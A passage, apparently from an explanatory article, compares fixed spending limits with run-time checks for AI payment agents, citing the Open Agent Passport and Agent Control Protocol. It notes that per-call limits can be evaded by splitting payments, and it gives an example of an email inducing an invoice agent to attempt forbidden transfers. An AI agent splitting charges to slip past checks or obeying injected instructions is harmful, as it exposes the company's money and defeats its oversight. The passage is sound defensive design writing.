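The strongest argument for fixed limits is that the company can examine them before any money is at risk, and they don't depend on current data or on Maria's attention. The Open Agent Passport relies largely on such limits. If an agent with a limit of 100 dollars per transaction tries to charge 500, the check blocks the charge, however convincing the agent's reasons are.

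Fixed limits can also miss payments split across several calls. The Open Agent Passport has this problem because it checks each call separately, though Uchibeke plans to add running totals. His specification also allows a call to be referred to a person, but the reference implementation doesn't support this yet.

Decisions made at run time can use current facts, but each additional fact may be wrong, missing or influenced by an attacker. If decisions depend on an agent's history, an attacker can even use that history to disrupt the company's work. In Agent Control Protocol, for example, if an email induced the invoice agent to attempt three forbidden transfers within ten minutes, the protocol would temporarily block all of the agent's work, including legitimate payments.

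The two methods suit different duties.

| Duty | Fixed limit | Run-time decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap the loss from one payment | Sets the ceiling of 2,000 euros | May set a lower one for a task |
| Keep the payment sub-agent out of the mailbox | Gives it no such permission | Not needed |
| Pay the right account | Cannot do this if accounts change | Compares the account with the register |
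| Keep several agents within one total | Sets the total | Reserves and counts the money |
| Hold back a disputed payment | Cannot do this | Checks whether Maria has recorded a dispute |
| Judge an unusual payment | Defines when to ask | Leaves the decision to Maria |

If a run-time check and the fixed limits conflict, the stricter one should apply. A run-time check may refuse a payment that the limits allow, but neither the agent nor the decision service should be able to raise the limits during a task. The company can set them by working out how much it could afford to lose if every run-time check failed. The ceiling on each payment does not limit the total loss, but if the bank also enforces a cap of 10,000 euros a day, the company can lose no more than that in a day through the agent's credential.
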